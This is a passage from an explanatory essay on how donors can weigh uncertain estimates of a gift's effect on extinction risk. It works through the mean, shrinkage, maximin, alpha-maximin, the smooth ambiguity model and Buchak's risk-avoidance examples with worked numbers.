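| A backfire would be moderate | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1 |
| The project cannot backfire | 1% | 1% | – | 5 |
| The risk is high and the project is very effective | 2% | 6% | 1% | 46 |

Each estimate is a reduction in the probability of extinction, measured in billionths. The second estimate is zero because, if the donor gives, the foundation will spend its own money on something that has no effect on extinction. A reduction of one billionth is worth eight lives if the donor counts only people now alive.

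The mean of the five estimates is

(−2 + 0 + 1 + 5 + 46) ÷ 5 = 10,

but the median is only 1. Without the highest estimate, the mean is also 1. No estimate in the set is close to 10, and a donor who reports "an expected reduction of 10 in a billion" is mostly reporting the last row.

Doubling the 46 raises the mean from 10 to 19.2, whereas doubling the 5 raises it only to 11. The weight on the highest estimate matters just as much. If the donor gives it a probability q and shares the rest equally among the other four, the mean is

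46q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 45q.

This is 10 when q is 20%, but 1.9 when q is 2%. Few people can tell whether they give an assumption about pandemics a 2% or a 20% chance of being right.

None of this shows that the mean is wrong. If the last row has a one-in-five chance of being correct, then most of the expected good comes from that possibility, just as most of a lottery ticket's expected value comes from the jackpot. Dropping the highest estimate because it is high would bias the result downwards. The donor should drop it only if she finds a fault in its assumptions, and she should check the other rows just as carefully.

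She might try to reduce the influence of the 46 by using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. It suits positive quantities that differ by orders of magnitude. For instance, the geometric mean of the tournament's 1% and 6% is about 2.4%, while the arithmetic mean is 3.5%. The geometric mean of the three positive estimates for the gift is the cube root of 1 × 5 × 46, or about 6.1.

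But including the estimate of zero makes the product zero, so the geometric mean is zero however large the other estimates are. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't help, because the answer depends on which number she picks. If she still leaves out the −2, the geometric mean is about 1.2 with 0.01 in place of zero, and about 0.12 with 0.000001. Negative estimates are worse. The product of −2, 1, 5 and 46 is negative, so it has no real fourth root. The geometric mean of −2 and −8 comes out as +4, which would make a gift that is harmful on both estimates look beneficial.

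Even where it can be calculated, the geometric mean of two probabilities is not their expected value. If a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the expected probability is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. A donor might still use a geometric mean to combine several noisy measurements of one positive factor, such as the baseline, but she needs the arithmetic mean to average estimates of her gift's effect.

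### Why the sign matters more than the width

Suppose the estimates for another gift run from 1 to 1,000 billionths, while those for a third run from −2 to 3. The second gift has a far wider spread, but a donor choosing between giving and doing nothing can ignore the spread, since every estimate favours giving. Although the third gift's spread is narrow, she can't choose until she decides how much weight its negative estimates deserve.

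It is therefore more useful to know which estimates fall below the value of the donor's best alternative. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest is a poor measure of spread for this purpose, and it has no meaning when the lowest is negative. For a donor who would otherwise do nothing, the alternative is worth zero. If she would otherwise buy bednets and counts only people now alive, it is worth the 250 lives that bednets would save, which is equivalent to cutting the risk by about 31 billionths. Only the estimate of 46 is above that. If she thinks 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, one billionth is worth 100,000 lives, and every estimate for her gift easily beats bednets except the zero and the −2. The more lives a donor thinks are at stake, the more her choice depends on whether the gift helps or harms.

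Rethink Priorities found the same pattern when it compared two kinds of project. Under strong ambiguity aversion, projects with a larger expected effect but less certainty about whether they would help or harm became worse than doing nothing, while projects with a smaller but more reliable benefit remained valuable.

A product of positive factors is positive however wide their ranges, so uncertainty about those factors can't give the estimate the wrong sign. The result is negative only if the project's expected harm from backfiring outweighs its expected benefit. If the baseline is ten times higher than the donor thought, the project's effect is ten times larger, whether it helps or harms.

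Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that the effective altruism movement has paid too little attention to very harmful interventions. The movement relies on the idea that the best charities do orders of magnitude more good than the average one. Kokotajlo and Oprea accept this "heavy tail" of very good interventions, but think the arguments for it also support a heavy tail of very harmful ones. One of those arguments is that effectiveness is the product of many independent factors. This explains why harms could be as large as benefits, but it cannot show that harms occur.

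Their argument about crowding out does give a reason to expect them. Like Jacinta at the pond, someone who takes on an important goal may keep out a more competent person, and the loss can then be as large as the success would have been. Suppose the donor's project lowers the risk by 3 in a billion, but has a 15% chance of deterring a better team that would have lowered it by 30. The expected effect is

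3 − 0.15 × 30 = −1.5 in a billion.

Nobody needs to build a pathogen or publish anything dangerous for this to happen, and the project may meet all its own targets.

Kokotajlo and Oprea also warn against judging a class of interventions by its best members. If 99 gifts out of 100 each lower the risk by 1 billionth and the remaining one raises it by 200 billionths, the average gift raises the risk by about 1 billionth. A donor who looked up a few past gifts of this kind would probably find only good ones and could easily conclude that backfires don't happen.

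On the other hand, almost any gift looks harmful if the donor imagines a bad enough backfire, so she needs a standard for which possibilities to include. One reasonable standard is to describe how the harm would happen and ask whether she would accept an equally speculative story about a benefit. Experiments have accidentally produced dangerous viruses, so she has good reason to include a backfire for research on pathogens. She has less reason to include one for a gift that pays for better ventilation in hospitals, although even that gift could crowd out someone else's.

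### Inside each estimate or across the set

Each of the five estimates is already an average. It combines the 95% chance that the project has no effect with the smaller chances that it works or backfires. The donor could instead leave these possibilities separate, as she would if every run of a simulation first decided whether the project worked. Her beliefs would be the same, but her set of estimates would look very different:

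| Assumptions | If the project works | If it backfires | If it has no effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backfire would be severe | 100 | −600 | 0 | −2 |
| A foundation would have paid anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A backfire would be moderate | 100 | −300 | 0 | 1 |
| The project cannot backfire | 100 | – | 0 | 5 |
| The risk is high and the project is very effective | 1,200 | −200 | 0 | 46 |

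All figures are in billionths. In the first row, for example, the average is 5% × (80% × 100 − 20% × 600) = −2.

With equal weight on each row, the mean is 10 whether or not the donor averages within rows first, so the choice doesn't matter to someone who maximises expected value. Under maximin, which values a gift by its lowest estimate, the gift is worth −2 if she averages within rows and −600 if she does not. Skipping the averaging also lowers the median from 1 to 0, because most of the separate results are zero.

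Averaging the results before applying maximin can reverse the ranking of two gifts. Suppose that, on the worst assumptions about another project, it is equally likely to lower the risk by 44 billionths or to raise it by 50, for an average of −3. The original gift ranks higher if the donor averages first, since −2 is better than −3, but the other project ranks higher if she keeps the results separate, since −50 is better than −600.

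Ellsberg's urns suggest which uncertainties should produce separate estimates and which should be averaged within each estimate. A player considers several proportions of red balls for the unknown urn, but for each proportion she averages over the balls she might draw. If she treated every possible draw as a separate estimate, the lowest estimate for a bet on either urn would be winning nothing, and maximin would give her no reason to prefer the known urn. Similarly, a donor who makes separate estimates for success and failure is treating ordinary risk as ambiguity.

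By this reasoning, the chance that the project fails should be included in each estimate, at least if she has good grounds for the 5%, such as a long record of similar projects. If the 5% is a guess, she should make more estimates using other values. If those values range from 0.5% to 50%, the estimate of 5 becomes a range from 0.5 to 50, and the −2 becomes −0.2 to −20. The overall range is wider, but no estimate changes sign, and the lowest is still far above −600.

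Whether a vaccine design can work depends on biology, which is already fixed, like the contents of the urn. The donor might therefore make one estimate assuming it can work and another assuming it cannot. Whether the trial runs out of money is more like the draw of a ball. But many causes of failure are a bit of both, so two careful people could divide them differently.

A donor who cares only about catastrophes actually prevented or caused has a reason to keep the results separate, because she doesn't value lowering a probability in itself. But she would have to divide the results further than the table does, separating the cases in which a catastrophe happens from those in which it doesn't. Her worst case is then that the gift causes human extinction, which is −1,000,000,000 in these units. Any gift with some chance of backfiring has the same worst case, so maximin ranks all such gifts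 equally.

### Whether the spread should matter at all

Someone who maximises expected value can object that once she has weighted each estimate, she needs only the mean, not the spread. If one gift reduces existential risk by a mean of 10 billionths and another is certain to reduce it by 9 billionths, the first does more good in expectation. Choosing the second means giving up an expected 8 lives to avoid feeling uncertain, and the people who would have benefited have no reason to share that feeling.

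This is a strong argument if the weights are good. In the example, each estimate had a weight of one fifth only because the table had five rows. Suppose the donor splits the last row in two, with baselines of 2% and 1.9%. These rows give estimates of 46 and 43.7, and the mean of the six rows rises from 10 to 15.6, although she has learned nothing. She could avoid this by giving each version half the original row's weight, but that requires judging which rows belong together.

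But she may not need exact weights. If the alternative is certain to remove 3 billionths, the gift is better whenever 1 + 45q is greater than 3, which happens when q, the probability of the highest estimate, is above about 4.4%. A donor who is confident that q is at least 10% can give without settling on a figure, but one who thinks it could be anything from 1% to 20% can't decide this way.

A separate problem arises when the donor chooses among many projects. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the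 highest estimate means picking the one with the most favorable error. With ten such options the figure would be about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5.

The effect is weaker when the true values are far apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to some of their figures, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. But it is a serious concern for existential risk, where estimates can be wrong by orders of magnitude. If a donor compares twenty projects by their mean estimates, and each mean depends mostly on its highest estimate, she will tend to choose the project that someone overestimated the most.

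Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine new evidence with a prior, meaning what one believed before seeing it. The result is often called shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards the prior. If the prior and the errors both follow the normal distribution, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean),

where k = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance). The noisier the estimate, the smaller k is, and the closer the result is to the prior.

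Suppose the donor believes that gifts of this size typically remove about 1 billionth, with a standard deviation of 3 billionths. Her five estimates have a standard deviation of about 20, so if they were independent measurements of the same quantity, their mean of 10 would have a standard error of about 9. Then k = 9 ÷ (9 + 81) = 0.1, and the adjusted estimate is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. A second project has a lower mean of 6 but a standard error of only 3, so k is 0.5 and the adjusted estimate is 3.5. The donor should now prefer the second project because she is maximising expected value with better estimates, not because she dislikes ambiguity.

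Much of what looks like ambiguity aversion may be sensible shrinkage of this kind. A donor who says "I don't trust that 46" may mean that she thinks it unlikely to be true, in which case she should give it less weight. Ambiguity aversion goes further and gives extra weight to the worse estimates even after she has made every estimate as accurate as she can. In the formula above, shrinkage leaves the adjusted estimate between the prior mean and the original one, so it can't make a gift look harmful if both of those are positive. Ambiguity aversion can make the gift look harmful if any estimate in the set is negative.

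Shrinkage needs a prior, however, and the answer can depend heavily on which one the donor uses. If she thinks the effects of such gifts vary with a standard deviation of 30 instead of 3, k rises from 0.1 to about 0.92, and the adjusted estimate for the first project rises from 1.9 to about 9.3. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which develops a correction for experimental results, warns that Bayesian analysis may be especially sensitive to the prior when people report only selected results. Where there are many past experiments, researchers can base the prior on their results, but nobody has measured how much any past gift changed the risk of extinction. And if Kokotajlo and Oprea are right about heavy tails in both directions, a normal prior is a poor choice because it understates how common very large benefits and harms are.

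A donor without a defensible prior could try several and keep the adjusted estimate from each. The new set of estimates already allows for some of the errors. If she then applies an ambiguity-averse rule to that set, she should avoid penalising the same error twice, once by shrinking the estimate and again by giving it less weight.

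## Aggregating the set with maximin and related rules

A donor may have made her estimates as accurate as she can and still have no good grounds for weighting them. She then needs a rule that turns the whole set into one value. For the $1 million pandemic gift, the set is −2, 0, 1, 5 and 46 billionths, and the mean is 10 if every estimate counts equally. Other rules that economists have developed for such cases can give anything from −2 to 46. This section assumes that the donor values every life equally, so each estimate can stand in for an expected utility.

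### Maximin

Maximin values the gift at its lowest estimate, −2, so a donor who could otherwise do nothing should keep her money.

The standard formula comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over all P in C.

Here f is an option, u(f) is the utility of its outcome, C is a set of probability functions, and E_P is the expected value under a function P in C. The donor calculates the expected utility of the gift under each function and keeps the smallest. Under the theory, C also contains every mixture of two of its functions, but this doesn't change the minimum, because any mixture of her five sets of assumptions gives an estimate between −2 and 46.

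The statistician Abraham Wald had recommended a rule of this kind in 1950 for problems in which the experimenter has no prior probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences lead to it. They kept most of the usual axioms of expected utility theory but weakened the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers option f to option g, then learns that a coin toss will decide whether she gets the option she picks or some third option, h. Independence requires her to still prefer f, whatever h is. The reasoning is that her choice between f and g makes no difference if she gets h.

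Ellsberg's unknown urn shows why someone might reject independence. A player is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Independence implies that tossing a coin to pick the colour is worth as much as either bet. But the coin fixes her chance of winning at one half, while she doesn't know her chance of winning either bet alone. If she dislikes ambiguity, she should prefer the coin toss, because it hedges one bet with the other.

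Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only where h is a constant, an option whose result does not depend on the facts she is unsure about, because mixing in a constant can't hedge anything. They add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which, if she is indifferent between f and g, she must like a mixture of the two at least as much as either. The other main axioms are more familiar and require that she can compare any two options, that her preferences are transitive and change continuously, and that she never ranks an option below another when it is at least as good in every state of the world.

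Someone satisfies these axioms if and only if she chooses as if she applied maximin to some set C. C is unique unless she is indifferent between all options.

The words "as if" matter because the theorem derives the set from a person's choices. A donor can't use it to decide which estimates to include. The player who treats the share of red balls as anything from 0.4 to 0.6 knows that the urn might contain no red balls, but she leaves that possibility out of C because she doesn't take it seriously enough. Defenders of maximin can therefore answer the complaint that the rule is paranoid by pointing out that it uses the worst member of C, which need not be the worst possibility anybody can imagine.

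### Combining the lowest and highest estimates

Uncertainty aversion is the most contestable of these axioms, because people don't always dislike ambiguity. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci 2002) describes an experiment in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley, California, would pay an average of about $41 for a pair of bets on the temperature in San Francisco but only $25 for a similar pair on Istanbul. But other experiments found people who preferred the ambiguous bet. The paper therefore drops uncertainty aversion and keeps the rest of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

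Without that axiom, they find the set by looking for preferences that hedging cannot change. Someone "unambiguously" prefers f to g if mixing both with any third option, in any proportion, would not change her preference. They prove that she has such a preference exactly when f does at least as well as g under every probability function in a certain set. By this test, a gift whose estimates run from 1 to 1,000 is unambiguously better than doing nothing, but the pandemic gift isn't, because its estimates include −2.

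For options that the set does not settle, the value must lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest expected utility:

V = w × lowest estimate + (1 − w) × highest estimate.

Ghirardato and colleagues allow the weight w to differ between options, but it must be the same for any two options that rank the probability functions in the same order. α-maximin is the special case in which w is the same for every option. *Ambiguity from the Differential Viewpoint*, a longer version of the work, gives the axioms for α-maximin. Maximin is the extreme case with w = 1.

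For the pandemic gift, the formula comes to 46 − 48w:

| Weight on the lowest estimate (w) | Value of the gift (billionths) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.75 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.96 | about 0 |
| 1 | −2 |

Under this rule, a donor should keep her money only if she is very averse to ambiguity. She must give the lowest estimate about 23 times as much weight as the highest.

The estimates of 0, 1 and 5 don't affect the result. A gift with estimates of −2, 40, 44, 45 and 46 would get the same value for every w, although its mean is 34.6. This also makes the usual labels misleading. Theorists call a person with w = 0.5 neutral towards ambiguity and one with a higher w averse to it. But a neutral donor values the pandemic gift at 22, more than twice its mean, and an ambiguity-averse donor with w = 0.6 still values it at 17.2. The midpoint of a set equals its mean if the estimates are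 spread symmetrically, but estimates of existential risk reduction usually aren't.

In this example, the rule matches the mean at w = 0.75, but only by coincidence. Suppose the donor had twenty estimates instead of five, with one of −2, one of 46 and eighteen of zero. The mean would fall to 2.2, but α-maximin with w = 0.75 would still give 10.

Readers also have to check what α means, because some authors use it as the weight on the lowest value and others as the weight on the highest. Greaves and colleagues put it on the lowest, as Ghirardato and colleagues do, so their α is w. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in a 2023 article on charitable giving, puts it on the highest, so her α is 1 − w. With α = 0.75, the pandemic gift is worth 10 if α is on the lowest value and 34 if it is on the highest. The two are easy to confuse. In a footnote on Ellsberg's urns, Greaves and colleagues take the chance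 of drawing black from the unknown urn to be between 40% and 60%, and write that a person with α above 0.5 prefers the unknown urn. But on their own formula, a bet on that urn is worth 0.6 − 0.2α, which is below one half when α is above 0.5, so that person prefers the known urn.

### The smooth model

The smooth model uses all the estimates. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, value an option by

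V = Σ μᵢ φ(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the expected utility under the i-th probability function, μᵢ is the probability that this function is the right one, and φ is an increasing function that expresses the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule ranks options by their means. If φ is concave, meaning that it gets flatter as x rises, bad estimates pull the value down further than equally distant good ones pull it up, and the person is averse to ambiguity.

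One convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. With a = 0.1 and equal weights, the calculation for the pandemic gift is as follows:

| Estimate x | exp(−0.1x) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.221 |
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.607 |
| 46 | 0.010 |
| Average | 0.749 |

To turn the average back into billionths, the donor looks for the single effect that would give the same φ:

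−10 × ln(0.749) ≈ 2.9.

She is indifferent between this gift and one that she knows will lower the risk by 2.9 billionths.

The middle estimates now affect the value. If the 5 became 40, the value would rise from 2.9 to 4.6, while the α-maximin value would not change. Raising the highest estimate has almost no effect. Doubling the 46 would raise the value by only 0.03, and no increase could bring the value above 2.93.

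Klibanoff and colleagues show that the exponential form represents constant ambiguity aversion. If every estimate rises by 3 billionths, so does the value of the gift. The strength of the aversion then depends only on a:

| a | Value of the gift (billionths) |
|---|---|
| 0 (in the limit) | 10 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.61 | about 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 10 | −1.8 |
| Infinite (in the limit) | −2 |

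With no aversion, this rule gives the mean, and it approaches maximin as the aversion becomes infinite. However, the aversion parameter a depends on the unit of the estimates. A donor who converts her estimates from billionths into present lives multiplies them by eight, so she must divide a by eight. If she keeps a at 0.1, the rule values the gift at −2.5 lives, and she rejects a gift she meant to accept. Maximin and α-maximin don't have this problem, because changing the unit changes the estimates and the result in the same proportion.

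The axioms behind the smooth model treat uncertainty as having two stages. A person maximises expected utility both when she chooses between lotteries with known odds and when she bets on which probability function is right, but she may be more cautious about the bets. The last axiom connects the two stages by having her treat an option as a bet on which probability function is right. For each function, the bet pays the sure result that she considers as good as the option under that function. The shape of φ reflects how much more cautious she is about these bets than about the lotteries.

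Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate this with a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets different answers. The manager might think there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed. That 20% is much shakier than the 20% chance in a fair lottery, and the manager may want to be more careful when relying on it. The donor is in a similar position when she compares the specialists with the superforecasters.

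The model requires weights, so a donor who looked for an alternative to the mean because she couldn't say how likely each estimate was to be right still has to say it. Her answer affects the result less than it would affect the mean. Raising the probability of the highest estimate from 2% to 20% takes the mean from 1.9 to 10 but the smooth value only from 0.9 to 2.9. But someone who trusts her weights still faces the objection that she could use them to maximise expected value. To justify not doing so, she has to argue that poorly supported probabilities deserve more caution than well-supported ones, even when the numbers are the same.

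The smooth model separates what a person believes from how she feels about it. Klibanoff and colleagues argue that maximin conflates the two. If one donor's set is wider than another's, she may have less information, or she may be more cautious about the same information, and we can't tell which from her choices. If the set is supposed to represent only information, maximin allows just one attitude, which is to consider only the worst case.

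α-maximin separates the two on paper, because the set and w are different inputs. An observer may still be unable to tell them apart. In Ellsberg's example, someone who thinks the share of red balls lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and has w = 0.75 values a bet on either colour at 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45. Someone who thinks the share lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and uses maximin also values it at 0.45. The two players will bet identically on this urn. A donor who knows her own estimates can at least write them down before she chooses w, which stops her from adding caution once when she picks the set and again when she picks the weight.

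Critics also dispute the claim that the smooth model separates belief from attitude. In 2010 the economist Larry Epstein challenged the model with thought experiments in the style of Ellsberg's. Its developers replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the experiments pose no difficulty for it and show some of its strengths compared with maximin.

### Three programmes with the same expected value

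Buchak uses α-maximin to ask whether ambiguity aversion counts against reducing existential risk. She imagines a world with three possible futures: a very bad one with a utility of −100, a neutral one with a utility of 0 and a very good one with a utility of 100. The very bad and very good futures are both unlikely. A donor can pay for one of three programmes:

- A steady increase programme makes the neutral future slightly better. Distributing bednets is an example.
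- Existential insurance makes the very bad future less likely, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might.
- An existential lottery ticket makes the very good future more likely. Buchak's examples include colonising Mars.

She sets the numbers so that all three have the same expected value. The steady programme adds just over 1 unit of utility in the neutral future, which comes to exactly 1 on average. Insurance moves a probability of 0.01 from the very bad future to the neutral one, and the lottery ticket moves the same probability from the neutral future to the very good one, so each adds 0.01 × 100 = 1.

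Now suppose that nobody knows how far insurance shifts the probability. The shift could be anywhere from 0.01 − s to 0.01 + s, so the gain in expected utility could be anywhere from 1 − 100s to 1 + 100s. With weight w on the lowest value, insurance is worth

w(1 − 100s) + (1 − w)(1 + 100s) = 1 + 100s(1 − 2w)

more than the status quo. The steady programme is worth 1 more, whatever w is. If s is 0.005 and w is 0.75, insurance is worth 0.75, and an ambiguity-averse donor prefers the steady programme. At w = 0.5 she is indifferent. The range is symmetrical here, so the neutral setting does agree with the mean.

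The same formula applies to the lottery ticket if its effect is equally uncertain. α-maximin depends only on expected utilities, and moving a probability of 0.01 from −100 (disaster) to 0 raises expected utility by as much as moving it from 0 to 100 (paradise). An ambiguity-averse donor therefore discounts both programmes equally, even though only one of them protects against disaster.

Buchak calls people risk-avoidant if, when they know the probabilities, they give more weight to worse outcomes and less to better ones. In her model, a person starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds each successive gain in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Someone who maximises expected utility uses the probability itself. Buchak illustrates risk avoidance by squaring the probability, which shrinks small probabilities proportionally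 the most.

Suppose the very bad and very good futures each have a probability of 10%. With squared probabilities, the status quo is worth

−100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = −18.

Insurance raises the chance of avoiding the very bad future from 0.9 to 0.91, and the total becomes

−100 + 0.91² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = −16.19,

a gain of 1.81. The lottery ticket raises the chance of the very good future from 0.1 to 0.11, which gains only (0.11² − 0.1²) × 100 = 0.21. The steady programme makes the neutral future better by 1.25, and the gain is 1.25 × (0.9² − 0.1²) = 1. So a donor who avoids risk prefers insurance to the steady programme, and the steady programme to the lottery ticket. A donor who likes risk has the reverse order. Neither puts the steady programme first.

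Buchak finds this surprising, because people often defend bednets by saying they don't want to gamble. If the programmes are equally good on average, disliking risk in how the world turns out is a reason to favour the programme that acts as insurance, and only ambiguity aversion can justify ranking the steady programme first.

A donor may dislike both risk and ambiguity, in which case the first attitude favours insurance and the second counts against it. Buchak combines them by calculating the risk-adjusted value under each probability function and then applying α-maximin. With s = 0.005 and the squared probabilities above, insurance gains between 0.90 and 2.72. Its combined value is 2.72 − 1.82w, which exceeds the steady programme's 1 if w is below about 0.95. In this example, a donor with a moderate dislike of risk prefers insurance unless their dislike of ambiguity is extreme.

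Buchak points out that the result has limits. It shows which way each attitude shifts the choice, but a programme with a much higher average can still win. If insurance added between 2 and 10 units, even maximin would rank it above the steady programme. The example also treats the status quo as unambiguous, which matters a great deal if the baseline risk is in doubt.

Buchak also keeps s at or below 0.01, so insurance can turn out useless but never harmful, which makes it look safer than many real projects. If s is 0.02, insurance can backfire. The gain then runs from −1 to 3, and the formula gives 1 + 2(1 − 2w) = 3 − 4w, so insurance is worse than the status quo for any w above 0.75. The break-even w for the pandemic gift is higher, at 0.96, because its highest estimate is much further from zero than its lowest.

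### How much depends on the extreme estimates

All three rules can change their answer because of one bad estimate. Suppose someone sends the donor a paper that describes a new way for the project to backfire, and she works out that it would bring the gift's effect to −50 billionths. She doubts the paper and gives it a small probability, sharing the rest equally among her original five estimates. The value of the gift becomes:

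| Probability of the new estimate | Mean | Maximin | α-maximin (w = 0.75) | Smooth model (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not included | 10 | −2 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | −50 | −26 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 9.4 | −50 | −26 | −8.0 |

Under maximin and α-maximin, it matters whether the donor includes the paper in the set, but not how credible they find it once it is included. The smooth model does depend on the paper's probability, but a 1% chance is still enough to make the gift look harmful, because the exponential function grows so fast for large negative estimates. With this φ, a donor who wants to be only mildly cautious may end up very cautious about large harms.

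α-maximin is just as exposed at the other end. Doubling the 46 to 92 raises its value at w = 0.75 from 10 to 21.5, which is more than the mean rises. A rule that many people would choose for its caution therefore gives an enthusiast with one enormous estimate more influence than the mean does. Maximin ignores the enthusiast completely.

Defenders of these rules can reply that the set should not include every estimate anyone has suggested. One version of this reply admits only probability functions in which the donor's confidence is above some threshold. This helps with the doubtful paper, but the result can then depend heavily on where the threshold is set. Under maximin, the gift is worth −50 if the paper is just above the threshold and −2 if it is just below.

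A donor who runs a simulation has a similar problem. The more draws she takes, the further apart the lowest and highest results tend to be, even though her beliefs haven't changed. Maximin would then rate an option lower just because she took more draws. She can avoid this by using fixed percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, instead of the lowest and highest results. But percentiles depend on how likely each result is, so she can no longer claim to do without weights.

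Ignoring the middle of the set is easier to defend. If the donor has no weights, the number of estimates between the extremes is uninformative, because it depends on how finely she divided her assumptions. When she split her most optimistic row into two nearly identical ones, the mean rose from 10 to 15.6. With equal weight on each row, the smooth value also rose, from 2.9 to 4.7. Maximin and α-maximin give the same answer before and after the split.

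This defence doesn't cover every case. A second gift might have estimates of −2, 20, 20, 20 and 46 on the same five sets of assumptions as the pandemic gift. It would be better than the pandemic gift on three sets and no worse on the other two, so a donor could see that she should prefer it without using any weights. But maximin ranks the two gifts equally, as does α-maximin for every value of w.

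α-maximin fails in this way only when the options' extreme estimates are tied. Greaves and colleagues point out that the rule always prefers an option that stochastically dominates another according to every probability function. That is, the option is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Such an option has a higher estimate on every set of assumptions, so its lowest and highest estimates are both higher. When the extremes are tied, a donor can fix the problem by comparing the tied options row by row.

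### When doing nothing is worth zero

Doing nothing is the donor's baseline, so its expected difference is zero on every set of assumptions, and it is the only option with no ambiguity. Under maximin, a gift therefore beats doing nothing only if every estimate in the set is positive. Even one estimate of −0.001 rules the gift out, however good the others are. A gift to reduce existential risk can nearly always crowd out a better one or spread dangerous knowledge, so a donor with a wide enough set of estimates will never make such a gift if she can keep her money instead.

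Some people would accept this result because they think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and they would rather not fund a project that may, on a reasonable view, make extinction more likely. Savochkin's *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making* gives a less strict version of this idea. The decision maker compares each option with a given default under every plausible probability function, and discards any option that can't guarantee a certain level of utility relative to that default. If the donor's default is doing nothing, she keeps the pandemic gift as an option when she tolerates an expected harm of up to 3 billionths, but not when she tolerates only 1 billionth.

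Another reply is that donors seldom face a choice between one gift and nothing. Suppose the donor could also fund a ventilation project with estimates of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 2 billionths. Its maximin value is 0.5 billionths, which ranks it above both the pandemic gift and doing nothing. So following maximin need not lead to inaction, and often means funding projects with small but dependable benefits. But the ventilation project has a mean of 1 billionth and the pandemic gift a mean of 10, so if the equal weights are right, choosing ventilation saves 72 fewer present lives in expectation.

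Another cautious rule, minimax regret, favours giving. Savage had suggested it, and Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish it from maximin. The regret of an option, on a given set of assumptions, is how far it falls short of the best available option. If the donor gives and the lowest estimate is right, she has done 2 billionths worse than by doing nothing. If she keeps her money and the highest estimate is right, she has done 46 billionths worse than by giving. Under minimax regret, she should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is to give. Like maximin, the rule uses no weights, and a missed opportunity counts as much as a harm of the same size.

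The result of maximin also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the donor set up the payment last month, and it will go through tomorrow unless she cancels it. Doing nothing now means giving, and relative to that, cancelling has estimates of 2, 0, −1, −5 and −46 billionths. Because the lowest estimate is negative, she should not cancel under maximin. But if she had not set up the payment, she should not give under maximin. The evidence and the possible effects on extinction risk are the same in both cases.

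Greaves and colleagues note that "doing nothing" may not be a coherent idea, or may have no moral weight, and that either would be a problem for preferences about the difference one makes. A defender of maximin could insist on one baseline for all such decisions, such as the project not getting the money, but she would need a reason to choose it over the payment already on its way. She could also apply maximin to how good the world will be instead of to the difference her gift makes, which would require no baseline.

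Less extreme rules mostly avoid the reversal. Under α-maximin, giving is better than not giving if w is below 0.96, and cancelling is worse than not cancelling if w is above 0.04. A donor whose w is between those figures gives in the first case and doesn't cancel in the second. The smooth model with a = 0.1 gives the same result, with the gift valued at 2.9 and the cancellation at about −30. Minimax regret can't produce the reversal, because it compares the two options directly with each other.

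## Rethink Priorities' model and what it found

Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities applies an ambiguity-averse rule to many simulated estimates. To compare gifts across causes, she measured their value in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

### From inputs to estimates

For a project meant to reduce existential risk, the inputs are the probability that it has any effect, the probability that an effect is good, the size of good and bad effects, and how long the project affects the risk. Each run of the simulation draws values for the uncertain inputs and calculates the resulting change in the probability of catastrophe. The model multiplies this change by the value at stake to get one estimate of the expected difference the project makes.

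Rethink Priorities compares two projects. The higher-risk one is less likely to have an effect, and its effect is less certain to be good, but its expected effect is larger. The lower-risk one is more reliable and does less on average. Duffy describes these two only in words in the report's summary, but her second 2023 report, which borrows much of the method, lists inputs for twelve hypothetical projects. Two of them have nearly the same expected effect and very different odds:

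| Input | Reliable project | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any effect | 90% | 20% |
| Probability that an effect is good | 90% | 55% |
| Reduction in risk if it is good (basis points per $1 billion) | 5 to 15 | 50 to 150 |
| Size of a backfire, as a fraction of a good effect | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Average reduction (basis points per $1 billion) | 7.2 | 6.9 |

The reliable project lowers the risk in 81% of cases, does nothing in 10% and raises the risk in 9%. The gamble also raises the risk in 9% of cases, but lowers it in only 11% and does nothing in the other 80%. A donor who maximises expected value should be almost indifferent between the two.

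### Rank weighting

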